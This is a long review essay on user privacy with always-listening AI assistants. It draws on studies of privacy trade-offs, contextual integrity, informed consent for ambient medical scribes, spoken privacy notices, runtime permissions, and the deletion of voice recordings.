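*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) used an experiment to estimate how much people would pay for privacy. Each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical AI assistant subscriptions, and could decline both. The plans varied at random in monthly price and in whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. A privacy feature's dollar value is its effect on people's choices divided by the effect of a one-dollar change in price. The most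 concerned users valued avoiding human review at more than $15 a month and keeping their conversations out of training at almost $7.

These people could put a price on privacy because they knew from the experiment exactly what they would be giving up, which supports the idea that people can estimate privacy losses when someone spells them out. But the analysis left out the choices in which people took neither plan, so the prices describe trade-offs among people who would accept some plan. People like the 30% who refused every service in the 2019 survey would have little effect on these prices. The plans also covered the user's own conversations with an assistant, and participants did not price the exposure of a friend.

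*Negotiating Privacy with Smart Voice Assistants* (2026) measures the balance without using money, by subtracting each person's standardized score for perceived benefits from their standardized score for perceived risks. A result of zero means that someone is equally far above or below the participants' average on both, not that they think the benefits equal the risks. The index can identify people who lean toward caution, but it can't show whether they think the assistant is worth it.

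### Which benefits people find convincing

*Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,053 social media comments in English and Chinese about the Looki L1, a wearable camera released in August 2025. The camera captures short clips through the day, and AI turns them into daily summaries and an archive that the wearer can search. Many commenters may have reacted to videos about the device without trying it, and some of their worries were about images rather than speech.

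Many commenters thought it would help people with dementia, memory loss or a disability. Others suggested using it to look after older people and children, to record discussions at school, to replace a diary or to gather evidence in case of a crime.

Help with memory also stands out in studies of assistants that only listen. In the *REMORA* survey, 22 of 50 people said such an assistant would be most useful in discussions with teachers or mentors, and 20 chose conversations at work. In both settings, people receive instructions they need to act on later. When Oh and colleagues asked what Jarvis should do besides correct mistakes, the most common request, made by only five people, was to remind people of a detail when they were stuck or had forgotten it. The 2019 participants likewise rated storing and retrieving information, but not recommendations, as more useful than general information.

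The benefit that people value most, reminders of past conversations, may also be one of those that require giving up the most privacy. An assistant can delete a conversation after recommending a restaurant, but to remind Dana in March what Luis said in October, it must have kept some record of it.

Other uses benefit the wearer by directly disadvantaging someone else. In the English-language comments that Ma and colleagues studied, people looked forward to using recordings against partners, friends or colleagues who denied having said something. One wrote, "The amount of arguments I could win." The comments about nursing homes and kindergartens raise a related problem, since staff or relatives might decide to use the device while residents and children are recorded. Chinese-language comments more often described the device as a way for employers to control workers.

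People can also appreciate a benefit without thinking that it justifies the data collection. In *From Framework to Practice* (2026), a survey of young people about voice assistants, respondents gave statements about convenience and better service average ratings of 3.14 and 3.15. They rated the statement weighing the benefits against privacy concerns lower, at 2.80, and statements about risks higher, at 3.53 to 3.72. These assistants mostly wait for a wake word, so one that listens all day would have to offer considerably more to persuade the same people.

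### Whether information belongs in its new setting

Usefulness and sensitivity don't fully explain people's reactions. Participants in the 2019 survey rated conversations about relationships and health as similarly personal. Yet they were less comfortable with an assistant using conversations about relationships, by 0.88 points on the five-point scale when other factors were equal. Perhaps people are used to asking outsiders about their symptoms but not to having an outsider comment on their marriage.

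The theory of contextual integrity can help explain this. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that each setting has norms about what information is appropriate to gather and how it may spread. Sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from, whether or not the information is secret. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about a lump, but would be outraged if the doctor told her employer.

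Judging a flow of information under the theory means considering who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "in return for payment". Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle. Changing any of these five elements creates a new flow that needs its own justification.

In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) turned these elements into cards and used them to interview five people aged 62 to 85. The participants lived alone in New York City and had used an Amazon Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen, for at least five weeks. They sorted possible flows into appropriate and inappropriate ones.

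All five participants thought it appropriate for Alexa to send their answers to a health questionnaire to their doctor, and none thought it appropriate for an Amazon employee or contractor to receive them. But four thought it acceptable for Amazon's staff to receive the questions they had asked Alexa, while only one thought it acceptable for her doctor to receive them, and she had reservations.

A single ranking of information by sensitivity can't explain this pattern, and neither can a single ranking of recipients by trust. Part of it may still fit the calculus, since each recipient offers a different benefit. A doctor can treat an illness, for example, and Amazon can improve Alexa. But one participant, P3, explained her answer by what a doctor's job requires, saying, "My doctor doesn't have to know everything about me," though she had begun the interview by saying that she didn't care who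 knew what she said or did.

Benefits still affected what participants thought was appropriate. P4 objected to the maker of an exercise app learning when she exercised, then changed her mind when the interviewer suggested that this could help the company create more exercises. P1 came to accept Amazon learning when he used Alexa, as long as this would improve the product and he could say yes or no. Five participants are too few to show how common these views are, but their answers do show that the same person can consider both usefulness and the norms of a setting.

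### A birthday present for Luis

The two accounts differ most clearly when an assistant bases a kind suggestion on something a friend said in confidence. Suppose that on the walk, Luis tells Dana he has now been diagnosed with epilepsy and asks her to keep it to herself. That evening, the assistant on her phone suggests giving him a rail pass for his birthday the following week, because he can't drive.

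If Dana counts only what happens to her, she gets a thoughtful idea for a present and loses almost nothing, so the trade-off strongly favors the suggestion. The 2019 regression gives a similar result. The rail pass suggestion is very useful (5) but comes from a very personal conversation (5). Compared with a moderately useful suggestion (3) from a somewhat ordinary chat about films (2), it gains 2 × 0.61 for usefulness and loses 3 × 0.23 for sensitivity, a net gain of 0.53. The odds that someone would allow it are therefore about 1.7 times as high as for the film suggestion, if they are equally comfortable with both.

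They probably wouldn't be. If Dana were just one point less comfortable about the rail pass, the balance would fall to −0.15 and she would be slightly more likely to allow the suggestion about films. The answer therefore depends on whether she feels uneasy on Luis's behalf, because her unease is the only way his interests can enter the calculus.

Contextual integrity, a theory that judges privacy by whether information flows as people expected when they shared it, starts from what a speaker agreed to when telling the listener something. If the listener's assistant runs in the cloud, that flow changes in several ways.

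| Element | Luis tells Dana | The assistant finds a present |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Luis | Dana's phone |
| Recipient | Dana | The platform, and perhaps a search company or a shop |
| Person it is about | Luis | Luis |
| Information | His diagnosis | His diagnosis, or the fact that he can't drive |
| Terms | In confidence | Automatically, under terms that Dana accepted |

Luis told only Dana about his epilepsy, and now companies know about it too. That breaks the terms on which he told her, even if the suggestion is excellent and the companies keep the information perfectly secure. The present itself is fine. Friends often use what they know about each other's troubles to choose a gift, and Luis might be touched that Dana had thought about how he would get around.

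This points to a remedy that people could miss if they only compared usefulness with sensitivity. The assistant could interpret the conversation on Dana's phone and search only for "rail passes", so that no company received the diagnosis. The suggestion would be just as useful and the conversation just as personal, but the recipient would be much closer to the one Luis chose. This design would also score better in a calculation that included the chance of a leak, but only because it lowers the expected harm.

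Some people already share information in this way. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), 12 disabled people who used AI assistants told the assistants what they needed rather than naming their disability. They wanted the assistant to act reliably on that need and to keep what they said within the setting where they said it. They were talking about themselves, though, while Luis would have to rely on Dana's assistant to make the same distinction for him.

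Even when the assistant runs on the phone, it may keep a note of the diagnosis. Luis might see that note as an extension of Dana's memory or as a written record he asked her not to make. Contextual integrity works best where norms are well established, as they are for doctors. Friends have had little time to develop norms for software that remembers their conversations, so Dana and Luis could reasonably disagree about the note.

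Researchers can find out where such norms are forming by changing one element of an information flow at a time. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) uses this method for chatbots. Its respondents read short scenarios in which somebody receives their ChatGPT conversations, then rate how appropriate and how concerning each scenario is. Details such as the recipient's role, the purpose and the form of consent are chosen at random. A study of always-listening assistants could keep the present and the illness the same and vary only whether the diagnosis stays on Dana's phone, goes to the platform or reaches a shop. Half the respondents could answer as Dana and half as Luis.

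## What informed awareness requires and how it changes consent

Luis can object to the note about his diagnosis only if he knows it exists. Xia and colleagues suggested that CrossTalk participants may have felt comfortable partly because they knew how the software worked. If so, people might accept listening assistants more readily as they learn more about them. In a recent study, fuller information made medical patients less accepting, but what they learned differed from what CrossTalk participants could see on their screens.

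### Six levels of awareness

Informed awareness means knowing that an assistant is recording, what it infers, who receives the data and how long they keep it. The table divides this into six levels, using the café conversation as an example. Suppose Dana's phone is lying between the two friends with a live transcript on the screen, and the assistant has just run a search that mentions the seizure.

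| Level | What a person knows | What Luis knows |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | The device is listening | Yes, he can see the icon |
| Transcription | Software is turning speech into text | Yes, he can see his own words |
| Inference | What the software concludes from the text | No, he hasn't seen the guess that he has epilepsy |
| Recipients | Who gets the audio, the text and the conclusions | No, he doesn't know about the search company |
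| Retention | How long each recipient keeps them | No |
| Later use | What a recipient may do with them afterward | No |

Luis could truthfully tell a researcher that he understood the assistant was transcribing him, and he might say he was comfortable with that. If he then saw the search query, he might ask Dana to turn the assistant off.

The CrossTalk participants knew a little more than Luis because they could work out some of the program's inferences from its suggestions. But an assistant that keeps a memory can draw many conclusions without showing them.

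An icon or a transcript can convey the first two levels to anyone who sees it. The last three depend on contracts and settings that the people talking cannot see, so someone has to explain them.

Much of the recent evidence about such explanations comes from ambient scribes, programs that listen to a medical visit and draft the clinical note. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analyzed 74 official documents that affect how clinics use scribes, 13 of which discuss them directly. In leaflets for patients, hospitals emphasize that the processing is secure and that a clinician will check the notes. Privacy regulators pay more attention to whether a voice can identify someone, how long the vendor keeps the data and what else the vendor does with it. A patient who reads only the leaflet could still know little about the last three levels.

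### Fewer patients agreed after a fuller explanation

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) compared patients' responses to two explanations of an ambient scribe. After basic information, 84 of 103 patients (81.6%) agreed to its use. When the explanation also described AI features, data storage and corporate involvement, 57 (55.3%) agreed.

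The same 103 people answered after both explanations, so at least 27 of the 84 who accepted after the brief explanation (about a third) must have refused after the longer one. The number could be as high as 46 if all 19 people who refused after the brief explanation accepted after the longer one. Even then, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 46 to 19 only about once in a thousand times.

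However, these patients were saying in a survey what they would do, not deciding whether to let a doctor record them, although the paper uses the word "consented". The researchers used Dscout, a paid research app, to recruit patients of NYU Langone Health in New York who said they had already had a visit with an ambient scribe. Each received $30 for a 60-minute survey that combined questions about real visits with hypothetical scenarios about privacy and consent. Clinicians did ask for verbal consent at real visits, and the researchers watched 18 clinicians at work, but the two percentages come from the survey.

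Recruitment probably left out some of the people most likely to refuse. A patient who had always turned down scribes would have had no experience to report, and someone very protective of personal information might not join a research app. The percentages may therefore be too high for patients in general, although this doesn't explain why agreement fell from the first explanation to the second.

The order of the explanations could have affected the size of the fall, and Lawrence and colleagues do not report randomizing it. If patients read the brief version first, the extra details would have stood out in the longer one, and some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to object. But others who had just said yes may have said it again to be consistent, despite new doubts. Giving each explanation to a different, randomly chosen group would avoid both problems.

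It's also unclear which details changed people's minds. Corporate involvement may have, since 61 of the patients did not want the vendor to have their data. The AI features may have too. While 65 patients were comfortable with a scribe writing routine notes, only 44 were comfortable with it supporting treatment plans and 31 with it supporting diagnosis. Someone who refuses because they don't want software involved in their diagnosis isn't necessarily worried about privacy.

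The result still makes it hard to believe that more information reliably makes people more willing to be recorded. But awareness could explain some of the comfort that CrossTalk participants felt. Seeing a transcript can ease the suspicion that software is recording in secret, though learning that a company stores the transcript can create a new worry. Participants may also have been comfortable partly because of what they didn't know.

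Just having heard of a technology seems to make little difference to whether people consent to it. In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed patients in the waiting room of a fracture clinic in England. Among the 54 who answered the relevant questions, there was no significant link between having heard of ambient AI and being willing to opt in. But only 6 people said they understood it "very well", so the comparison was mostly between people who knew a little and people who knew nothing. With so few patients, the survey could also have missed a moderate difference.

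### Whether details correct people or alarm them

Suppose a patient agrees to an AI scribe because she assumes the hospital keeps the recording. When she learns that a software company stores it, she refuses. Her agreement was based on a mistake, so her refusal is a better guide to what she wants.

Many of the people who changed their minds in New York could have been in her position. Lawrence and colleagues describe the added details as facts about how the system works, not predictions of what might go wrong. If a company does hold the recording, a patient who objects is responding to a fact rather than overestimating a risk. She thought she was talking only to her doctor, and under contextual integrity the company would be a new recipient.

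But a plain fact may also lead people to overestimate a risk. A patient who hears that a company stores her data may picture hackers publishing it and think this is more likely than it is. Braunstein and colleagues suspected that the privacy warnings in their 2011 survey had this effect. A longer explanation could also bias the decision if it adds several drawbacks but leaves out further benefits, such as the doctor being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

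Brief explanations can also be one-sided. For *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (2025), Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues surveyed 1,893 patients of a California health system in early 2024, before the system introduced an ambient scribe. The patients read that a tool resembling a cell phone would listen and create notes, that the physician would review the notes, and that patients would be told about the device. The survey asked them to focus on the note-taking. The description did not mention a vendor or how long anyone would keep the audio.

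After reading this description, 48% of patients expected the scribe to improve their visit, 33% were neutral and 19% expected it to make the visit worse. Of their written comments about concerns, 39% were about accuracy and 15% were about privacy and security. Patients may care more about accurate notes, or the description may have influenced their answers because it was almost entirely about notes. The respondents may also be unrepresentative, since most were over 50 and from the fifth of patients who completed the emailed survey.

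To find out whether an explanation corrects people's beliefs or alarms them, researchers would have to measure those beliefs as well as willingness to consent. They could ask people, before and after they read the explanation, who receives the recording and how likely a leak is. If those who changed their minds had mostly been wrong about the recipient, the explanation gave them information they needed, but if their estimates of a leak rose far above the actual rate, it alarmed them. Neither the New York nor the California study included such a test.

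A visit with an AI scribe may calm some of a patient's fears and can show her that the doctor is more attentive, but it won't show her where the audio went. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (2026), most patients who had experienced a scribe found it helpful and wanted it at future visits, but the survey did not assess their views on privacy or trust.

Some people prefer to rely on trust. At the fracture clinic, 13 of the 54 patients said they would rather not be told if ambient AI was in use, while 28 wanted to know. One New York patient assumed that the hospital's lawyers and compliance specialists had approved the technology. It can be sensible to leave such checks to experts, as patients usually do with blood-pressure monitors.

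However, the person asking for consent may not know the answers either. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026), many physicians reported struggling to address concerns about data storage, access and breaches. An internist in the New York study became uncomfortable after the product team explained that data could be stored for up to a year and that the team would study the transcripts to improve the technology. Patients who trusted that doctor's judgment might have wanted to know about that discomfort.

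Most of the New York patients wanted the details. All but two said who had access to the recordings was important or very important to their decision, and all but four said the same about how the audio was used and where it was sent. Participants in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (2026), a UK focus group study, suggested letting people choose how much to read, which is one way to accommodate both groups. They wanted comprehensive information about consent, but worried that long information sheets would go unread.

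### What people assume when nobody explains

People who lack information about a voice assistant may fear that it does more than it does. In the focus groups for *Convenience vs. Control*, 26 Canadians aged 16 to 24 discussed assistants that mostly wait for a wake word. One wondered "what happens to the recording of your voice" and whether anyone saved it. Another owned an Alexa device with a mute button but wasn't certain it worked, so this participant may have lacked even the first level of awareness.

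Some also suspected that their speech influenced advertisements. One described opening Facebook Marketplace about an hour after a conversation and finding it full of rackets. Another avoided discussing medical matters with their parents near a phone. The researchers did not check whether speech had influenced any advertisement. The rackets could have appeared because of an earlier search or by coincidence.

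Accurate information could make some of these people more comfortable. If a mute button cuts power to the microphone, telling the owner so could ease their worry. An explanation of how an assistant works might reassure someone who imagined constant recording but put off someone who assumed that nothing left the device. A study that reports only the overall change in willingness would hide these opposite reactions.

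But reassurance works only if people see it and believe it. Participants said people don't read privacy policies, and one thought companies wanted "to keep that stuff hidden". Others struggled to find the settings. One participant didn't generally care how companies used their data, so more information might have made little difference to them.

### Spoken notices

A short spoken notice could reach people who would never open a privacy policy. Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy by Voice*, designed such notices for Alexa skills. They first interviewed 21 Alexa users and found that about half did not know that third parties provided the skills or that these third parties received users' information. One participant did not realize that the skill they used to play brown noise, a low rumbling sound, wasn't part of Alexa.

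From the interviews and earlier research, Sabir and colleagues chose five factors to vary:

- **Context:** whether the skill needs the information for its task.
- **Control:** whether the notice waits for permission or only informs the user.
- **Timing:** whether it comes before the skill asks for the information or after the user has answered.
- **Modality:** whether it is only spoken or also appears on the user's phone.
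- **Voice:** whether it uses Alexa's normal voice or a different one.

The researchers then made videos of a skill that keeps a to-do list. In half of them, it asked for a phone number to text reminders. In the others, it asked for a home address, which it didn't need, to "complete the profile". A tone and a notice of about ten seconds told the user that the skill would request personal information and send it to its third-party developers. Five factors with two options each make 32 combinations, but the researchers dropped 12 that were impractical, such as asking permission after the user had already given the information.

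In the experiment, 160 participants watched videos instead of talking to the skill so that they wouldn't disclose real personal details. Each person saw the original skill and five randomly chosen notices, all involving the same kind of request. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that Alexa should adopt each notice. The table gives the average ratings for notices that were only spoken.

| Spoken notice | Phone number (needed) | Home address (not needed) |
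|---|---|---|
| Alexa's voice, before the request, asks permission | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Alexa's voice, before the request, only informs | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Alexa's voice, after the answer | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Different voice, before the request, asks permission | 3.33 | 3.30 |
| Different voice, before the request, only informs | 2.62 | 3.25 |
| Different voice, after the answer | 2.51 | 2.60 |

Participants preferred to hear the notice before the request and in Alexa's normal voice. Adding a phone notification made no clear difference. The effect of asking permission was also uncertain, partly because the researchers could test it only in notices that came before the request.

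Changing the voice lowered the odds of a higher rating by 66% when the skill asked for a phone number and by 45% when it asked for an address. Yet in the interviews, one person had wanted a "third-party voice" for warnings about skills, and another thought a separate voice would naturally signal that someone else was involved. An unfamiliar voice might irritate people but still help them notice they were dealing with another company.

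The experiment can't settle this because it did not test whether people understood more after hearing a notice. Participants rated how much they liked each notice and how inconvenient it was. The researchers could have asked them afterward who would receive the phone number, then compared the answers for the two voices. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the most popular notice was the most informative or just the least annoying.

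Even a user who listened closely to the whole notice would have learned only that unnamed developers would receive some personal information, not how long they would keep it or what they might do with it later. One participant wanted Alexa to specify that the information was a home address. Adding such details would lengthen the notices, which had already extended a 38-second interaction to an average of about 54 seconds.

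### Why notice is harder during a conversation

People filling in a web form can see what a company is asking for before they type anything, and the company can explain beside each box why it needs the answer. When Dana turns on her assistant, neither she nor its maker knows that Luis will mention a seizure. A notice at the start could warn Dana and Luis that their conversation might include health information, but the same warning would apply to almost any conversation.

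People's willingness to be listened to can change with the topic. In the New York survey, 65 of 103 patients said a scribe would not change how they behaved at a routine physical examination. But 36 expected to censor themselves when talking about mental health, and 53 when talking about illegal activity. A routine visit can turn to either subject without warning, so a patient who agreed to the scribe at the start may no longer want it to listen.

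Software can give a more specific warning when people type. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, built a panel that opens when someone tries to send a chatbot a message containing certain personal details, so the user can remove or disguise them before sending it. An assistant that listens to speech can't give this warning in time, because when it recognizes that Luis is talking about a seizure, it has already processed what he said.

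The software also has to recognize what is sensitive. The chatbot panel looks for names, contact details, dates of birth and social security numbers. If someone typed Luis's remark into the chatbot, the panel would flag his name but not his seizure. Telling people in advance what an assistant will infer is even harder, because it makes inferences only after hearing the conversation.

People may also join a conversation midway. Suppose Mina sits down after Dana has explained the assistant to Luis. Mina could learn from an icon that the microphone is on, if she sees it and knows what it means, but she has missed the rest of Dana's explanation. The assistant could repeat a spoken notice for her, though this would interrupt the conversation. If the notice said that the friends were discussing health information, people at the next table would hear it too.

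When notices are repeated, people stop paying attention to them. One of the Alexa users compared frequent warnings to installing software, when people click "next" without reading the terms. Repetition can also make people stop using a product. A participant in the Canadian focus groups deleted an app because it kept asking for permissions, and another said they didn't have the energy to take every precaution.

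People disagree about how often they should get a notice. Of the 160 participants in Sabir and colleagues' study, 63 wanted one only the first time they used a skill, 60 wanted one whenever the skill requested personal information, and 31 wanted one occasionally. The participants had watched a few videos in about fifteen minutes, so their answers don't show how they would feel after hearing the same notice for a month.

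At the fracture clinic, 36 of 54 patients wanted to give consent at every visit or every time the clinician used ambient AI. This is manageable for someone who sees a doctor a few times a year. But a person wearing an assistant all day might have dozens of conversations, and people would soon ignore a notice before each one.

An assistant could instead notify users only when it starts to share a new type of information. Two of Sabir and colleagues' participants wanted notices only when a skill requested a new type of information. Dana's assistant could stay quiet while it looked up trains, then alert her before it first sent health information to a search company. A permission prompt at that point would let her refuse. She would hear fewer notices, each about something new. But the assistant would have to recognize health information even when nobody used a medical word, and it could easily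 miss that Luis was revealing something about his health when he said he can't drive until spring.

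## Control over use, retention and deletion

If Dana's assistant asks before sending health information to a search company, she can refuse that transfer. Refusing doesn't switch off the microphone, undo the guess that Luis has epilepsy or remove his words from the transcript. A company can truthfully tell customers they are in control while giving them only one or two of the controls they might want.

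### Five controls

| Control over | What Dana could decide in the café | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | To switch the assistant on only while they plan the route | Anything Luis says in those minutes |
| Interpretation | To stop it drawing conclusions about health | His words, which stay in the transcript |
| Recipients | To keep the conversation from the search company | What the platform does with it |
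| Actions | To approve calendar entries before anyone else sees them | What the assistant hears and keeps |
| Deletion | To erase the conversation that evening | Whatever happened before she erased it |

*Privacy Controls for Always-Listening Devices* (Malkin, Egelman and Wagner, 2019) points out that granting Siri or Alexa permission to use a phone's microphone does not limit what the assistant might hear or how it will use the data. Most permission systems rely on facts about the data, such as which app wants it, without examining the data itself. They cannot distinguish a chat about trains from a chat about a seizure if the same people have both at the same table. The paper concludes that privacy controls for these devices would have to examine what people say.

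Some software must interpret a sensitive sentence in order to withhold it. The 2019 paper assumed that people could trust the platform with all the audio, and aimed to protect them only from other companies' apps. This does little for someone who mainly distrusts the platform.

### Asking permission during a conversation

The same three researchers later tested a way to control who receives what an assistant hears. *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, 2022) studied requests for approval that appear when an app tries to use something it heard, which are called runtime permissions. Assistants like Dana's were not yet on sale, so the researchers ran a Wizard of Oz study, in which a researcher does the work the software is supposed to do.

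The researchers recruited 23 pairs of people who already knew each other, about half of them couples, through Craigslist ads. Each pair joined a video call and talked about cooking dinner, making weekend plans and going on vacation. A shared screen stood in for the assistant's display. A researcher listened, typed keywords into a search engine and pasted the results onto the screen, typically 5 to 25 seconds after the remark that prompted them.

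In the imagined system, apps could analyze the whole conversation but could not send any of it over the internet without approval. If somebody asked whether it was warm in Hawaii, a bell rang and the screen showed a request to let the weather app share the word "Hawaii". Participants answered "allow" or "deny" out loud.

Each pair tried three designs. In the first, the assistant asked for permission every time before an app shared something. The second let people set rules, such as always allowing the calendar app to use dates. In the third, the assistant supposedly learned people's preferences, so it asked only once or twice for each app. The researchers simulated the learning because they doubted that software could do it well at the time. Each pair used the first design for five minutes, then the other two for ten minutes each, in random order.

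All the participants, including those who wanted more control, found it annoying to be asked for permission every time. Rules reduced the interruptions, but nearly half of them found the rules confusing. They weren't sure whether "always allow" applied to the app or only to the words they had just said. One person assumed the permission would expire at the end of the day, but it lasted indefinitely.

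A slight majority preferred the learning design to rules, although a sizable minority did not want an algorithm deciding for them. Learning from refusals could also lead to errors, because people who refused an ordinary request usually did not need the service, such as directions to somewhere they often went. Software trained on that refusal might treat the destination as private.

The researchers also tested whether people would notice an app asking for something it shouldn't have. In each session, an app unrelated to the conversation asked to share the last thing somebody had said. One offered celebrity gossip, another offered bedtime stories and the third controlled a light bulb. Participants allowed fewer than a quarter of these requests, mainly when they weren't paying attention or had got used to saying yes. They allowed most requests from the other apps.

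This is encouraging, but these requests were easy to spot. People planning a vacation have no use for a bedtime story, and might refuse one without thinking about privacy. A travel app that asked for their destination and then sold it to advertisers would have looked normal. Few participants suspected anyone was trying to collect their data. Most treated the strange requests as bugs, and some blamed their own accents.

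With the rules and learning designs, people could also open a screen to see and change what the assistant had decided for them. Only a minority did, mostly out of curiosity, and many forgot about the screen. They might check more often at home, where mistakes would matter more. Malkin and colleagues also described a fourth design, in which the assistant approves every request and the user can review them later. Most people preferred it to the three they had tried, but the researchers expected it to protect privacy poorly because so few people would review the requests.

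### Unwanted actions and unwanted copies

Participants worried much more about what the assistant might do than about what would happen to their data. They didn't want it to buy tickets, message a friend or cancel tomorrow's dinner before they had finished discussing it. When they did worry about data, they most often mentioned financial details such as card numbers. Some mentioned gossip, and only two brought up medical information.

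People may really care more about actions, but an unwanted purchase is also easier to imagine than an unwanted copy of a transcript. It is easier to notice too, because it appears on a bank statement, whereas the copy may never be discovered. The conversations were also about recipes and trips, which gave people little reason to think about illness.

Having the assistant ask for approval before every purchase or message would address the most common worry, but it would not limit what the assistant hears or keeps. A company could therefore resolve most of the complaints in this study and still store every conversation indefinitely.

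A little under half of the participants said that permissions helped them trust the assistant, but only one thought the permission system alone would protect a credit card number read aloud near it. Others said they would leave the room or unplug the device. Some said they distrusted the assistant itself as well as its apps, and app permissions don't address distrust of the assistant.

### Wanting the assistant but not the constant listening

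By the end of the interviews, nearly all participants said they would adopt a proactive assistant. Malkin and colleagues report in their results that only a couple of people objected to continuous listening in general, but write in their recommendations that the majority "were not comfortable with always-on continuous listening". They give no count for either statement because they considered the study too small for statistics, so it is unclear how many people wanted the assistant but disliked the listening.

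Both statements could be true if people wanted the assistant but expected to turn it off much of the time. Participants considered an off switch very important, and some wanted the assistant to listen only when they started a conversation with it. Each person may also have been agreeing to an improved version that suited them, rather than the one they had tried, just as the engineers would use AutoMeet if someone solved its privacy problems. More than half of the pairs asked, without prompting, for the assistant to recognize individual voices, and others wanted parental controls or a list of banned words.

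Few participants mentioned privacy when they first described their reactions, but most raised some concern later, either on their own or when the interviewer asked. A short questionnaire like CrossTalk's could miss concerns that people need time to think of. An hour of permission requests and questions about privacy may also have made people more worried.

The researchers recommended that an assistant listen continuously only during conversations or short periods that the user chooses. It could then approve apps' requests automatically, but it would still ask before taking any action with consequences, and would block financial information and other sensitive topics by default. Dana could turn it on to plan the trip and off afterward. It would miss useful conversations she hadn't thought to include, and Luis could still mention his seizure while it was on. She would also have to remember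 to turn it off, which five participants said they would forget to do.

### Whether people use the controls they have

Controls that people must remember to use have not worked well. Malkin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people rarely mute their smart speakers. Muting also makes a speaker useless until someone unmutes it, so people who never mute theirs may simply want it to work.

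Tools for reviewing recordings don't have that drawback, but few people use them either. For *Understanding and Improving Usability of Data Dashboards for Simplified Privacy Control* (2021), Sharma and Mondal surveyed 80 people in the United States in September 2020 who used Google's voice assistant, mainly on Android phones. Google's My Activity page lets such users see and delete their stored recordings and transcripts. Half of the participants had heard of the page, but only 3 visited it more than once a month, and 9 had ever gone there to delete something.

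Participants did have recordings they would rather not share. The researchers showed them some of their own stored data, selected partly because it might be sensitive. Participants were uncomfortable with Google having 121 of 669 audio clips and 61 of 358 transcripts, or about 18% of the total. Everyone in the study had agreed to share their assistant data with the researchers, so people more protective of their recordings probably did not take part.

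Most participants found the page easy to use, with an average rating of 4 out of 5 for finding what they wanted. The amount of data was a bigger obstacle. The median participant had about 838 stored items, and Google let them delete items one at a time or delete everything from a range of dates. Sharma and Mondal built a tool that sorted recordings into possibly sensitive categories. Participants rated its accuracy at 2.67 out of 5, but 65% said it helped them find sensitive data. After the study, 56% said they were very likely to delete something, though the researchers did not check whether they did.

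Reviewing recordings was hardly more common in a newer survey, reported in 2024 by Le, Wang and colleagues in *Towards Real-time Voice Interaction Data Collection Monitoring and Ambient Light Privacy Notification*. The survey covered 100 people in the United States who used voice assistants, mostly Alexa. Of the 78 who believed that their assistant kept recordings, 60 never reviewed them. Eight of the 18 who did review them never deleted any, so only 10 of the 78 deleted recordings at least sometimes.

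Most of the people who never reviewed their recordings thought reviewing them was unnecessary, and a quarter didn't know that they could. Some may have thought so because they didn't know what the recordings contained. After all 100 participants saw an example of Alexa recording a private conversation by mistake, 58 were surprised and concerned, and the number who considered a review option necessary rose from 83 to 92.

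Le and colleagues then gave 10 Alexa users a browser extension that counted the recordings Amazon had marked as unintended or impossible to understand. Seven people shared their totals, and these recordings made up between 6% and 25% of what Amazon had stored. One person had 3,751 such recordings out of 15,836. Some were probably noise, since the count included anything Alexa couldn't make out.

People can benefit from a control they rarely use. Someone who deletes one recording a year may be deleting the only one that mattered to them. But they have to know the recording exists and be able to find it, which would be much harder with an assistant that transcribes all day than with one that mostly stores requests for music.

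### Whether feeling in control makes people reveal more

Even controls that people rarely use could affect what they say. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) describes three experiments in which students revealed more personal information when they felt in control of its release. The paper compares them to drivers who take more risks because they are wearing seat belts.

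In the first experiment, 132 students answered questions about their lives for a new campus networking site. They could skip any question. The researchers told one group that the site would publish everyone's profile, and told the other group that it would publish a randomly chosen half. Students in the second group were less likely to have their answers published, but they answered 61.5% of the most intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. Brandimarte and colleagues explain this as a reaction to losing control over whether their answers became public.

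Feeling in control also seemed to distract people from who would see their answers. In the second experiment, 200 students learned that either students alone or students and faculty would have access to the site. Adding faculty made students noticeably less willing to answer intrusive questions when publication was uncertain, but made much less difference when it was certain.

The third experiment gave people more control instead of less. Researchers asked 134 students about behavior such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. One group read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. The others gave permission by ticking a box, either once before the questions began or beside each question, so they could answer without allowing publication. Students with these boxes allowed the researchers to publish more answers, especially to sensitive questions. One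 group could also choose whether to publish their gender, age and country of birth, which would make them easier to identify, and everyone in it agreed.

Brandimarte and colleagues distinguish between releasing information, others accessing it, and others using it. The boxes let people control the release of their information, but not the use that causes the harm. Dana could make the same mistake with an assistant that asks before sharing anything with an app. Each prompt might reassure her, but it doesn't affect what the platform does with the transcript.

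However, these students were deciding whether to answer written questions, one at a time. People in conversation rarely stop to decide whether to say each sentence, and these experiments didn't include conversations near a microphone. Participants in the 2022 permission study were also less easily reassured, and all but one would have taken other precautions with a credit card number. But the interviewer had specifically asked them about it, and people may be less careful when nobody mentions the danger.

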